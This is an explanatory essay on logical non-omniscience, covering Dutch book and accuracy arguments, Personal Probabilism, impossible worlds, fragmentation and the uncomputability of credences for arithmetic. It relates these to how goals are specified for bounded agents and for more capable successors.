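# Logical non-omniscience and the specification of goals to bounded agents

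## What logical omniscience assumes and what a bounded agent lacks

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it believes. The standard theories of knowledge, probability and rational choice all contain it, usually as a by-product of axioms that each seem harmless. Under this assumption, anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win. People and machines fall well short of this because they have limited time, memory and computing power for reasoning. An agent with such limits is called a *bounded agent*, and the study of logical non-omniscience is about belief and choice in such agents.

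### How the assumption gets in

The older version of the assumption comes from epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) states that an agent who knows a claim knows all of its consequences. This follows from how epistemic logic models knowledge, where an agent knows A when A is true in every possible world that the agent's information leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. A dog that never barks may or may not be there too, so two worlds remain open to her, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. Both contain a hen, so she knows there is a hen.

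Anything that follows logically from there being a hen in the yard is true in every world with a hen. It is therefore true in both of Zoe's worlds, so she knows it, however long the proof. The same result follows from the axioms, without reference to worlds. The rule of generalisation implies that an agent knows every theorem of the logic, and axiom K implies that an agent who knows A and knows "if A then B" also knows B. Suppose Zoe knows A, and "if A then B" is a theorem. She then knows the conditional by generalisation and B by K, without doing any reasoning.

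The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* founded this approach, acknowledged early in the book that a person may know one thing and fail to see that it entails another, particularly when both are complicated. He first responded by changing the terminology, calling it "indefensible" rather than inconsistent to know the premises and deny a distant conclusion. Critics replied that this term faults the claim, when the problem is the agent's limited powers. A milder defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is that the logic represents what is *implicit* in an agent's knowledge. This is coherent enough, but the logic then no longer represents what the agent can say or act on.

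In probability theory, the assumption applies to *credences*, which are degrees of belief given as numbers from 0 to 1. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because every way for A to be true is also a way for B to be true. For example, nobody should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

The definition of pi fixes the digit in decimal place 10^100, but that place is far beyond any that anyone has computed. With nothing else to go on, a sensible person would give each of the ten possible digits a credence of about 0.1. A perfect probabilistic reasoner can't do this. If the digit is 7, then "the digit is 7" is a mathematical truth, and every statement implies it, including 1+1=2. The inequality then requires the reasoner to be at least as sure of the 7 as of 1+1=2. If the digit is something else, "the digit is 7" is a contradiction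 and gets credence 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument with the 87,653rd digit and traces recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The example here uses a more distant digit because a laptop can find the 87,653rd almost at once.

Assigning the sensible credence and changing nothing else does not solve the problem. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, shows why, using a bet on whether the digit is odd or even. The bettor gives each answer a credence of 0.5. One answer is false, and in classical logic a false mathematical claim implies anything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. By the inequality, the credence in winning the billion must then be at least 0.5, so the bettor should pay up to $500 million to take part. The bettor doesn't need to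 know which answer is false, since both have the same credence.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that no single set of credences can respect every obvious implication and leave all the others optional. Suppose A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. An agent who respects each step has P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ), and so P(A₁) ≤ P(Aₙ), even if it is not obvious that A₁ implies Aₙ. Many proofs reach surprising conclusions by such a series of easy steps. The demand can be loosened, but this requires a criterion beyond obviousness. Ian Hacking, replying to Leonard Savage in 1967, proposed enforcing the inequality only once the agent has proved the implication.

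### Uncertainty that thinking could remove

Probability theory was made for a different kind of ignorance than not knowing a digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish the two kinds using a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs but not what it will output. In one case, the output depends on the input, which was set by a coin toss the observer did not see. The observer then has *empirical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the world that only observation can remove. In the other case, the program computes whether a certain digit of pi is even. The observer already has all the information needed to determine the output and lacks only the time to work it out. This is *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what follows from things already known.

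Most practical cases mix logical and empirical uncertainty, and observation can sometimes settle a logical question too, as when someone waits for a computer to finish a calculation and reads the result. Logical uncertainty is distinct because an agent with enough time and memory could remove it without any new observations.

Standard models of rational agents assume logical omniscience. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) represents the agents in these models with a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei can hold the whole game in mind, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He may be unsure which game he is in, but he always knows what a given game will do when he presses a given button. His formal counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers all computable environments and which no computer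 can run. The paper's bounded agent is Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, so she has to act without having worked everything out.

### What the assumption does to choice

Besides credences, theories of choice need a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number measuring how good it is by the agent's goals. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence that the action will lead to it. Under the standard theory, the agent should take whichever action has the highest expected utility.

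Elga and Rayo describe a case in which this advice goes badly wrong. Professor Moriarty has given John Watson a hard logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson gives the right answer by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. He must decide whether to make the tiny effort of reading it.

In an illustrative version of the case, survival has a utility of 1, the explosion has a utility of 0, and the effort of reading the note subtracts 0.001. The solution to a logic problem is a logical truth, so the standard theory treats Watson as certain of it from the start. Answering straight away then has an expected utility of 1 and reading the note first has 0.999, so according to the theory Watson should not look. But Watson is obviously a bounded agent. If his credence in his best guess is 0.1, answering straight away has an expected utility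 of 0.1, while reading the note first still has 0.999. Elga and Rayo argue that even if a *fully* rational Watson would already know the answer, there is a sense in which looking is the smart thing to do, and that the usual theory has no way to express it. This seems right, and it matters beyond puzzles because decisions about whether to look something up, run a calculation or ask for advice often have the same structure.

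Evidence about credences is indirect. Schwarz points out in *Logical omniscience* that "credence" is a theoretical term, and that the actual data are things like a customer miscounting and then complaining about the change, or a chess player making a terrible move. A defender of the standard theory can try to explain some of these away. A person who says "I don't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces" may only be unsure what the word means, which is ordinary empirical ignorance about English. But Schwarz thinks that many cases, including the chess player's, resist this kind of explanation.

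### Three ways to miss a consequence

The cases that remain are not all alike, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the conclusion takes too much computation to reach. With a remote digit of pi, the agent knows the method and lacks no information, but cannot carry out the work. The Riemann hypothesis is a less artificial example. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, about the distribution of the prime numbers, and its statement is relatively compact, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it only in November 2026, working with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A shorter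 proof may well turn up, but for generations mathematicians had accepted premises that settled the question without being able to say for certain which way.

More computation fixes this kind of failure when enough is available, so the failure comes in degrees. In *The problem of logical omniscience*, Estrup (2025) recasts the whole problem as a matter of degree. Estrup asks which consequences of what an agent accepts are accessible to her, rather than whether she knows them, and models the resources each inference uses as she works through a task with a strategy she chooses.

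In other cases the conclusion takes little computation, but the agent misses it because it never combines the premises it has in memory. Elga and Rayo describe two people looking at a six-letter crossword entry that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, and both would immediately say yes if asked whether it ends in MT, but only one of them manages to fill in the blanks.

Schwarz's chess player is in the same situation. The player makes a move that allows checkmate in two, and a friend then explains that the bishop can move to a certain square, leaving two replies that both lose. The explanation tells the player nothing new, since the player knew how the bishop moves and could see where it stood. Schwarz also describes explaining to a ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals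 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number is divisible by 3 exactly when a + b is. The daughter already knew each step of this explanation.

A prompt, or a better way of searching memory, can fix a failure of assembly. The formal idea goes back at least to Fagin and Halpern (1985). *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* includes a model in which an agent is a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters may contradict one another. Schwarz doubts that models which divide a mind into fragments fully capture these failures. People can typically combine two or three relevant facts but fail with seven or eight, which suggests a search that has become too hard more than a division between fragments. If so, there is no sharp line between failures of assembly and failures caused by needing too much computation. A usable test is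 still to point out the premises and see whether the agent then draws the conclusion without much effort.

Prompting would not help an agent who lacks the concept needed to pose the question. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, imagines Iggy, a member of an isolated tribe that has never heard of kangaroos. Iggy has no opinion about whether the eastern grey kangaroo lives as far north as the Cape York Peninsula. He has not even suspended judgement, since he cannot frame the thought. Yet if Iggy believes that there is a hen in the yard, then in a standard model he also believes that either there is a hen in the yard or the kangaroos reach Cape York, because the first claim entails the second. This happens partly because the models start from a fixed list of basic propositions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, and so do not allow for a proposition that the agent has yet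 to come across.

Unlimited time and memory would do nothing for Iggy here. Elliott contrasts this with a sentence of nearly infinite length, "Iggy believes that Jiggy believes that Iggy believes…", which no human brain could hold. Iggy has every concept in that sentence, so his trouble with it is one of cost. With the kangaroos he needs something from outside, a new idea or someone to teach it to him. (The literature often discusses all this under the name "awareness", which invites confusion. Elliott finds four meanings of the word in Fagin and Halpern's work, and one of them, being able to derive a claim within a given time, is again a matter of cost.)

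### Short objectives with endless implications

An *objective* is whatever someone has written or trained into an agent to specify what it should pursue, whether a formula, a program or a text. It differs from a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The agent has to work out those numbers from the objective, which is finite.

An instruction can determine the right outcome even when nobody can work out what that outcome is. Imagine a will that reads: "Give the house to the hospital if the digit of pi in place 10^100 is odd, and to the school if it is even." The wording is unambiguous, but no executor can find out whether the digit is odd or even. Learning more about the hospital or the school wouldn't help, and neither would asking the author, who knew what the words meant but not which outcome they implied. The best the executor can do is hold a credence of 0.5 in each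 answer and act on that.

Although nobody would write such a will, the objectives people do write can fail them in each of the ways above. Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling program never to keep a patient waiting more than four hours for admission and never to admit anyone without a senior doctor's signature, and suppose no senior doctor is on duty between midnight and six. The staff know all three facts, but they may not notice that the rules conflict until a patient arrives at half past midnight. Missing concepts also cause trouble. Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem what an agent should do when it discovers that its goal was specified in terms that do not match how the real world is structured.

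The same survey describes the situation where this matters most, in which one agent builds a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. The builder has to settle the objective before knowing what the successor will work out, and the successor has to respect the goals of a less capable agent that may have expressed them badly. The objective is short but its implications are endless, and because neither agent is logically omniscient, neither can know them all. The question is how to specify a goal under those conditions, and how an agent should act on one when it has worked out only some of what the goal implies.

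## Why theories of belief demand omniscience, and how to drop the demand

Logical omniscience is hard to give up because two well-known arguments seem to show that anyone who falls short of it is irrational. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, doubts this conclusion because of cases like that of a first-year student who has just learned to use truth tables. The student has to find out whether Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a *tautology*, a sentence that is true however the facts turn out. The arrow means "if … then", and a conditional counts as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

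| p | q | p → q | (p → q) → p | ((p → q) → p) → p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true |

The last column is true in every row, so the law is a tautology. A student who has not yet filled in the table might have a credence of 0.9 in the law and grow more confident with each row completed. Pettigrew sees nothing irrational in this, and that seems right. Yet the standard theory requires a credence of 1 from the start.

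### The case for certainty

The older argument, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about betting. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together guarantee an agent a loss, even though each bet is acceptable given the agent's credences. A ticket that pays $10 if a sentence is true should be worth $9 to someone with a credence of 0.9 in that sentence. They should therefore be willing to buy the ticket for anything less than $9 and sell it for anything more.

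Suppose the student sells a ticket on Peirce's law for $9.50. The law can't be false, so in every possible world the student pays out $10, loses 50 cents, and would have done better to refuse the bet. The argument's last premise is that credences are irrational if they commit a person to choices that are worse than some alternative in every world. The same argument works against any credence below 1, since there is always a price between the student's valuation and $10.

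Pettigrew does not endorse Dutch book arguments, and philosophers have raised many objections to them. But James Joyce reached the same conclusion in 1998 without appealing to bets. In his argument, a credence is better the closer it is to 1 if the sentence is true, or to 0 if it is false. A common measure of inaccuracy is the square of this distance. A credence of 0.9 in Peirce's law then has an inaccuracy of 0.01, and a credence of 1 has none. Since the law is true in every possible world, the student would be certain to improve by moving to 1.

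The argument doesn't depend on squaring in particular. It works with any continuous measure on which each credence expects itself to be the least inaccurate. (The plain distance fails this condition. Someone with a credence of 0.6 would expect to do better by that measure with a credence of 1.)

Both arguments depend on which worlds "every world" includes. Suppose we include one where Peirce's law is false. In that world the student keeps the $9.50, and a credence of 1 has an inaccuracy of 1, which is worse than the 0.81 for the student's credence of 0.9. The student's credence then no longer guarantees a loss, and no other credence is more accurate in every world.

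We can write each world as a row of numbers, with a 1 for each sentence that is true there and a 0 for each that is false. De Finetti proved that an agent's credences are safe from Dutch books exactly when they are a weighted average of these rows. Later work found that the same condition holds exactly when no other set of credences is more accurate in every world. If we allow only logically possible worlds, every row has a 1 for Peirce's law, so the agent's credence in it must be 1. If we add a world where Peirce's law is false and give its row a weight of 0.1, the credence is 0.9.

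### Counting the worlds the agent has left open

Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the standard theory, saw that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Ian Hacking responded by changing the Dutch book argument so that only *personally possible* worlds count. A personally possible world is a way things might be that the agent has not yet ruled out, even if it is logically impossible.

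Pettigrew gives a reason for this that is independent of the unwelcome conclusion it avoids. If only the actual world counted, anyone who carried an umbrella on a day that stayed dry would be irrational. But a choice can be rational without being the one that happens to turn out best.

Counting only the worlds that are possible given the nature of things is still too harsh. The civil rights leader Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so there is no possible world in which Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker and Ture was not. But someone who never learned that they are the same man is not irrational to leave that possibility open. Pettigrew argues that we should treat logic the same way. A choice is irrational when the agent could see, from its own limited position, that something else would be better. A person who has not reasoned far enough to rule out a world with finitely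 many prime numbers can't see what would follow from ruling it out.

If we replace logically possible worlds with personally possible ones, the two arguments support a weaker rule, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism. This rule requires an agent's credences to be a weighted average of the rows for the worlds the agent has not ruled out.

The rule becomes stricter as the agent reasons. In an example adapted from Pettigrew, an agent has credences in three sentences about the digit of pi in place 10^100. It has not yet thought about how the sentences are connected, so it has not ruled out any of the eight combinations of true and false.

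| A: the digit is 2 | B: the digit is 5 | C: the digit is a prime factor of 10 | What rules the world out |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | a digit cannot be both 2 and 5 |
| true | true | false | the prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5 |
| true | false | true | |
| true | false | false | the prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5 |
| false | true | true | |
| false | true | false | the prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5 |
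| false | false | true | the prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5 |
| false | false | false | |

At first the rule allows any credences, such as 0.1 in A, 0.1 in B and 0.05 in C. Then the agent works out that the prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5, so C is true exactly when A or B is. This rules out four worlds. The credence in C must now be at least as high as the credence in either A or B, and no higher than their sum, which puts it between 0.1 and 0.2. When the agent also notices that a digit cannot be both 2 and 5, that rules out one more world and the credence in C must be exactly 0.2, though the agent is still as uncertain about the digit as before.

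Betting shows why the original credences were acceptable only at first. An agent with credence 0.1 in A and 0.05 in C will pay $9 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true, and will sell a similar ticket on C for $6, which leaves it down $3. If A is true and C is false, the agent collects $100 and pays nothing, so the loss isn't certain while the agent considers that case possible. Once the agent has ruled it out, the best that can happen is that the two tickets cancel out, so the agent is certain to lose at least $3.

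### Learning a logical fact

Pettigrew treats observation and proof as the same kind of event. Seeing a goat rules out the worlds with no goat there, and completing a truth table for a tautology rules out the worlds where that tautology is false. The agent must then adjust its other credences. If it already had a credence in the sentence it learned, it can *conditionalise* by setting aside the worlds where the sentence is false and rescaling its credences over the rest. But some discoveries, such as what C means in the example above, rule out worlds without matching any sentence the agent had considered.

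For these cases, Pettigrew extends the two arguments to changes of credence over time. The agent's current credences should match a set of weights on the open worlds, and the agent should plan to remove the weight from any world it rules out and scale up the remaining weights to total 1. Suppose an agent knows what "A or B" means and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". The matching weights are 2/12 on both being true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. If the agent then learns that A and B are not both true, the remaining weights total 10/12, and dividing by that total gives credences of 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in "A or B".

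Science also needs a theory of logical learning. Astronomers had known for decades that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein found that his new equations for gravity explained the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the equations. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that the standard theory of belief has trouble accounting for this support. If E is the fact about Mercury and everyone is already certain of it, then P(E) = 1. The probability of any theory H given E then equals H's earlier probability, so E cannot support H. Philosophers call this *the problem of old evidence*. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, describes it more helpfully as a problem about new explanations of common knowledge.

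In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed that the support came from something Einstein *did* learn, which was that H entails E. That is a logical fact, so an omniscient scientist would have known it all along. Suppose, to illustrate, that a scientist already certain of E divides their credence as follows:

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| H is false | 0.20 | 0.60 |

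The scientist's credence in H starts at 0.2. The scientist drops the right-hand column after finding the derivation, and the credence in H rises to 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. It rises because this scientist thought a true theory of gravity was more likely than a false one to account for Mercury. With other starting credences, it might not rise.

Pettigrew adds that the scientist needs a separate credence in "H entails E". Someone who is certain of E already gives no credence to the case where H is true and E is false, so ruling out that case would change nothing.

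Garber's theory is less satisfactory as a general account of bounded agents. It limits an agent's credences to sentences that matter for the problem at hand, but still requires certainty about every tautology that can be built from them. Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that some of these tautologies will be extremely complicated. Skipper and Bjerring's criticism, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, seems more basic. They argue that people fall short of omniscience because their resources for reasoning are limited, not because their language is.

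### How much reasoning to require

Hacking's approach may demand too little. Eells objected that it counts people as rational as long as they are unaware of their own incoherence, however glaring. Someone who never thinks anything through will leave nearly every world open and so break no rule.

Pettigrew has two replies. The first is that Personal Probabilism does bind people who have done the reasoning. A logic teacher who has proved a formula many times, and whose credence in it somehow slips to 0.5, has broken the rule. The second is that people who haven't reasoned are open to criticism whenever the expected gain from thinking is greater than the expected loss. A later section develops this idea. These are good replies, but they leave a lot open. An agent who knows only that the remote digit of pi is one of the ten digits has ten open worlds, and Personal Probabilism allows a credence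 of 0.91 in 7, just as it allows 0.1 in each digit. The logical induction criterion, which the next section covers, is one attempt to constrain credences further.

Skipper and Bjerring show that trying to require only a little logic, by allowing only worlds that respect obvious inferences, brings back full omniscience. Suppose a sentence is true in some world but a distant consequence of it is not. A proof connects the two by small, obvious steps, so the world must violate at least one of them. A world that respects every obvious inference therefore respects every proof. Elga and Rayo's chain of inequalities, from the previous section, creates the same problem for credences.

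Skipper and Bjerring solve this problem by putting no logical restrictions on the worlds and representing an agent's competence by how its credences can change. They give each agent a number n, the number of inference steps it can carry out. Suppose B follows from A in n steps and the agent has a credence of 0.7 in A. The agent need not have any particular credence in B now, but some n-step course of reasoning would bring that credence to at least 0.7. Two n-step inferences in a row may take more than n steps, so the ability to make each small inference no longer implies omniscience.

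This model fits failures in which a conclusion takes too much computation to reach. A larger n represents a more capable reasoner, and no realistic n is large enough to derive a remote digit of pi. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the model covers only what agents can infer, not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory shouldn't require agents to draw every conclusion within reach, because doing so would fill their heads with trivia.

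Counting steps still leaves out how hard it is to find the right ones. In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, Artemov and Kuznets (2014) make a similar criticism of earlier step-counting logics. They point out that what an agent could know after n steps depends on it happening to reason in the right direction. They compare chess with tic-tac-toe. An omniscient player would never lose at either game when a non-losing strategy exists. Many adults know such a strategy for tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows one for chess.

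Artemov and Kuznets therefore measure knowledge by the size of a proof. A system passes their weaker test if, whenever it contains the statement "the agent knows F", it also has a proof of F whose length grows at most as a fixed power (such as the square or cube) of the length of that statement. Their stronger test also requires a fast procedure for finding the proof.

Standard logics of knowledge fail even the weaker test, unless every tautology has a reasonably short proof, which few computer scientists expect. "The agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F, so it contains no hint of how to prove F. Artemov and Kuznets turn to *justification logic*, in which a statement of knowledge also includes the reasons for it. They note that stating Fermat's Last Theorem didn't help anyone prove it, whereas the computer-readable proof of the Four Colour Theorem contains everything a machine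 needs to check it. A short objective is like the bare statement of a theorem, because it can determine what an agent should do without giving the agent a feasible way to find out.

### Awareness, impossible worlds and fragments

Step limits and complexity limits don't help much when the agent lacks a concept. Fagin and Halpern deal with this by keeping the ordinary possible worlds and adding an *awareness set*, the set of sentences the agent is aware of. The agent knows a sentence if it is true in every open world and is in the awareness set. To model Iggy, who has never heard of kangaroos, we leave every sentence about kangaroos out of the set.

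Awareness sets do not help with probabilities. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) prove that all the ordinary laws of probability still hold when awareness sets are added, because the sets affect only what the agent knows. If the remote digit of pi is 7, the sentence saying so has probability 1, whether or not it is in the agent's awareness set.

The models that do allow a credence of 0.1 in each digit use impossible worlds, which Jaakko Hintikka defended in 1975. Pettigrew's personally possible worlds are fairly close to ordinary possible worlds, since each sentence the agent considers is either true or false in them. In Halpern and Pucella's version, a sentence can be both true and false, or neither, and single probabilities need only lie between 0 and 1.

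Choosing which impossible worlds to include can be hard. Halpern and Pucella suggest that people describe worlds loosely and remove any that fail a simple test, rather than listing them one by one. An agent interested in whether k large numbers are prime can start with all 2^k combinations of answers. A quick test would show that 3 is prime, but not whether 2^24036583 − 1 is. As the agent does more computation, it can apply a stricter test and remove more worlds. This approach represents failures of computation well.

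The same method can represent a failure to combine premises. Halpern and Pucella describe rules under which female students may play sports and female faculty members may not. Someone who applies each rule separately will describe a world where one woman is both a student and a faculty member, and so is both permitted and not permitted to play. The hospital rules in the previous section conflict in much the same way.

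The best-known account of failures to combine premises, though, is *fragmentation*, which David Lewis proposed in 1982 and Robert Stalnaker, and later Elga and Rayo, developed. On this account, a mind holds several bodies of belief, or fragments, and different ones guide it in different situations. The crossword solver who cannot think of "dreamt" has the spelling in a fragment that the clue does not activate.

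### The missed checkmate

The chess player described by Schwarz, who missed a checkmate despite knowing every move involved, is difficult for all of these models.

In an impossible-worlds model, the player leaves open a world in which the move is safe. Schwarz doubts that this world can be plausibly described, because it must include what the player knows, which is that the bishop can reach the crucial square and that each of the two possible replies loses. Schwarz also objects that the player already had the relevant knowledge but failed to access it.

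A defender can answer the first complaint with Halpern and Pucella's loose descriptions. The player imagined the position after the move and judged it safe without filling in how play would continue, so there is no further fact about what the bishop does in that world. This seems a fair account of what careless players do, but it does not answer the complaint about access, because it does not explain why a player with all the relevant knowledge failed to rule the world out. Pettigrew also sets that question aside and deals only with how an agent should respond once it has ruled a world out.

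Fragmentation is meant to explain access, but in models where each fragment is a set of ordinary possible worlds, the agent is still logically omniscient within each fragment. A single fragment containing both the rules of chess and the position would therefore already contain the checkmate. To explain why a player misses it, the theorist has to say that the player keeps the rules and the position in separate fragments, even though the player uses them together on every move.

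Schwarz objects that people can combine a few facts but not many. The best reply is probably to let fragments come together gradually. Elga and Rayo's theory partly does this, since obvious consequences become available to the agent in batches as its attention shifts. But then much of the explanation comes from the limits on attention rather than from the division into fragments.

Artemov and Kuznets suggest that awareness arguably fits this kind of mistake, since a player who overlooks a checkmate usually hasn't thought of the opponent's move. "Aware" has to mean "attending to", because the player has all the concepts. The description is accurate, but the model doesn't predict the mistake, because whoever builds it has to decide which sentences to leave off the list and will leave off the checkmate because the player missed it.

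Limits on steps have the opposite problem. The friend's explanation is short and the player follows it easily, so the player can evidently manage that many steps. With about 30 legal moves in each position, the next three moves can go roughly 27,000 ways, and the friend picks out the few that matter. The player could have carried out the right line of reasoning but did not find it. A theory of how proof lengths grow also has little bearing on one position on an ordinary board.

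The example calls for a model of search through memory and possible lines of reasoning. Schwarz describes the general problem as retrieving information in the form a task requires from a store that holds it in many forms and may be badly indexed. Schwarz is not sure that any simple theory of this exists, since the failures may depend on details of how a particular mind works. That would make it harder to predict which consequences of a goal an agent will miss.

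### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers accept that nobody is logically omniscient but still think that ideal rationality requires it. Declan Smithies defends the claim that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about empirical matters, which he calls the Asymmetry Thesis. As Pettigrew presents the argument, we should believe whatever we have reason to believe, and the truth of a tautology is itself a reason to believe it. The second premise is the weak point. If a tautology's truth gives the student a reason to believe it before they finish the truth table, they cannot yet recognise that reason.

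Pettigrew reaches the same asymmetry with a different argument. An agent with no limits on computation, memory or time gives up nothing by reasoning, so it should do any reasoning that could improve its decisions or its accuracy. Observation would still take effort, because the agent would have to go and look. It could therefore rationally remain ignorant of many empirical facts, but not of logical ones.

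This defence of the ideal is more useful because it shows where the ideal applies. It also explains why more reasoning usually helps the rest of us, as long as it doesn't take too much time or effort. But it does not imply that a bounded agent should form its credences, or choose, as if it had already finished reasoning. For example, Watson should still read the note when he has only seconds before the bomb goes off.

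## Probabilities for mathematical claims that have not been settled

Personal Probabilism constrains an agent once it has ruled worlds out, but offers little guidance to an agent that has ruled out few. It would help to have a program that took any mathematical claim and returned a sensible credence, with all the credences together obeying the laws of probability, but no such program can exist.

A program could in principle compute a remote digit of pi and assign any claim about it a probability of 0 or 1, so omniscience about digits only requires enough computation. The obstacle to omniscience comes from claims about infinitely many cases, such as the claim that pi never contains a thousand 7s in a row. A program can search for such a run forever without establishing that there isn't one.

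### Why no program can do it

Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence is *provable* if the axioms prove it and *refutable* if they prove its negation. Coherent credences are 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one.

Suppose a program could calculate such credences, even if only to within 0.1. We could then write another program, R, that outputs "yes" if the calculated credence is above one half and "no" otherwise. R would output "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one. Its output for sentences that the axioms leave open doesn't matter.

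Kurt Gödel's method of self-reference lets us write an arithmetical sentence, D, that is true exactly when R outputs "no" for D. R always finishes, and the axioms are strong enough to prove the result of any finished calculation. So if R outputs "no" for D, the axioms prove D, and R should have output "yes". If R outputs "yes", the axioms refute D, and R should have output "no". R therefore can't exist, and neither can the program whose credences it rounds. (The argument assumes that the axioms do not contradict each other.)

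The proof doesn't rely on limits on time or memory, so faster computers would not help. Demski and Garrabrant make the point informally, saying that any computable beliefs about logic must leave something out because the tree of implications grows too large for anything to contain.

### Credences that arithmetic cannot even define

The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought of a theory of evidence as the design for a learning machine. He wanted its language to be rich enough for science and its probabilities to be in some sense accessible. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* how badly these two aims conflict.

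In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published a framework that adds empirical terms to the language of arithmetic, so that it can express claims such as "the fiftieth observed individual is a white swan". They treat arithmetic only as background, so they assign probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, including any that the axioms cannot prove.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If a formula defined the Gaifman–Snir credences, it could be used to pick out those sentences, because they are exactly the ones with credence 1. So no formula of arithmetic defines the credences. This is a much stronger result than that no program can compute them, since arithmetic can define many things that no program can compute, such as whether an unbounded search will ever succeed.

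Gaifman and Snir knew about this problem, so they required only that credences be definable for simple empirical sentences without "all" or "some". The credences for these sentences determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic. That seems right, because an agent could then have usable credences about swans but not about the mathematics in its theories of them.

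They trace the trouble to *Gaifman's condition*, which requires the credence in "some number has property F" to be the limit of the credences in "one of the first n numbers has property F" as n grows. In arithmetic, this forces credence 1 in every true sentence and 0 in every false one, though the condition sounds harmless and follows automatically if every world contains the same objects and each object has a name.

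One example is the claim that a thousand 7s in a row appear somewhere in pi. For each n, a finite computation settles whether such a run begins in the first n places, so a coherent agent has a credence of 0 or 1 in each of these smaller claims. If there is no run anywhere, all of these credences are 0, and so is their limit. The agent is then certain that no run exists, as if it had checked all of pi's infinitely many digits.

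Mercier and colleagues therefore try a weaker framework that drops Gaifman's condition and requires certainty only about what the axioms prove. The proof about R still applies, so no program can compute these credences, but arithmetic can define some of them. One way to define such credences is to go through all the sentences in order, accepting each one unless it contradicts what we have already accepted, in which case we accept its negation. Accepted sentences get credence 1 and the others get 0. Averaging several such lists, made from different starting assumptions, gives credences between 0 and 1.

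No program can carry this out exactly, because no program can always determine whether a contradiction will turn up later. A program can keep a provisional list and revise it whenever it finds a contradiction. The credences are then *computable in the limit*, which means that the program's guesses converge on the right answer, but without any indication of when they are close.

Mercier and colleagues prove that this is the best their framework allows, and they don't think it is good enough. At any stage, nobody can tell how far off the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. For instance, no program can approach every credence from below. Such a program would also approach the credence of each sentence's negation from below. Since the credences of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, this would give an upper bound converging to the sentence's credence, and the program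 would be computing the credences after all.

Many statistical methods also have only long-run guarantees, but statisticians often know how quickly the error shrinks as data accumulate. Mercier and colleagues have no such rate for their credences. They suggest looking for a middle ground, perhaps by using impossible worlds or by requiring only that an agent who has learned A and "if A then B" be certain of B.

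### What earlier proposals gave up

Garrabrant and colleagues review earlier proposals for such a middle ground. In 1950, I. J. Good gave up full coherence and suggested a weaker condition for limited reasoners. He later called estimates that change with thinking time "dynamic probabilities". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that such estimates can't be expected to obey the laws of probability because obeying them itself takes computation.

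In 1964, Gaifman described the credences that a reasoner with unlimited time should end up with, setting aside the problem of how to compute them. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and co-authors proposed credences with many attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program can approximate them, even in the limit.

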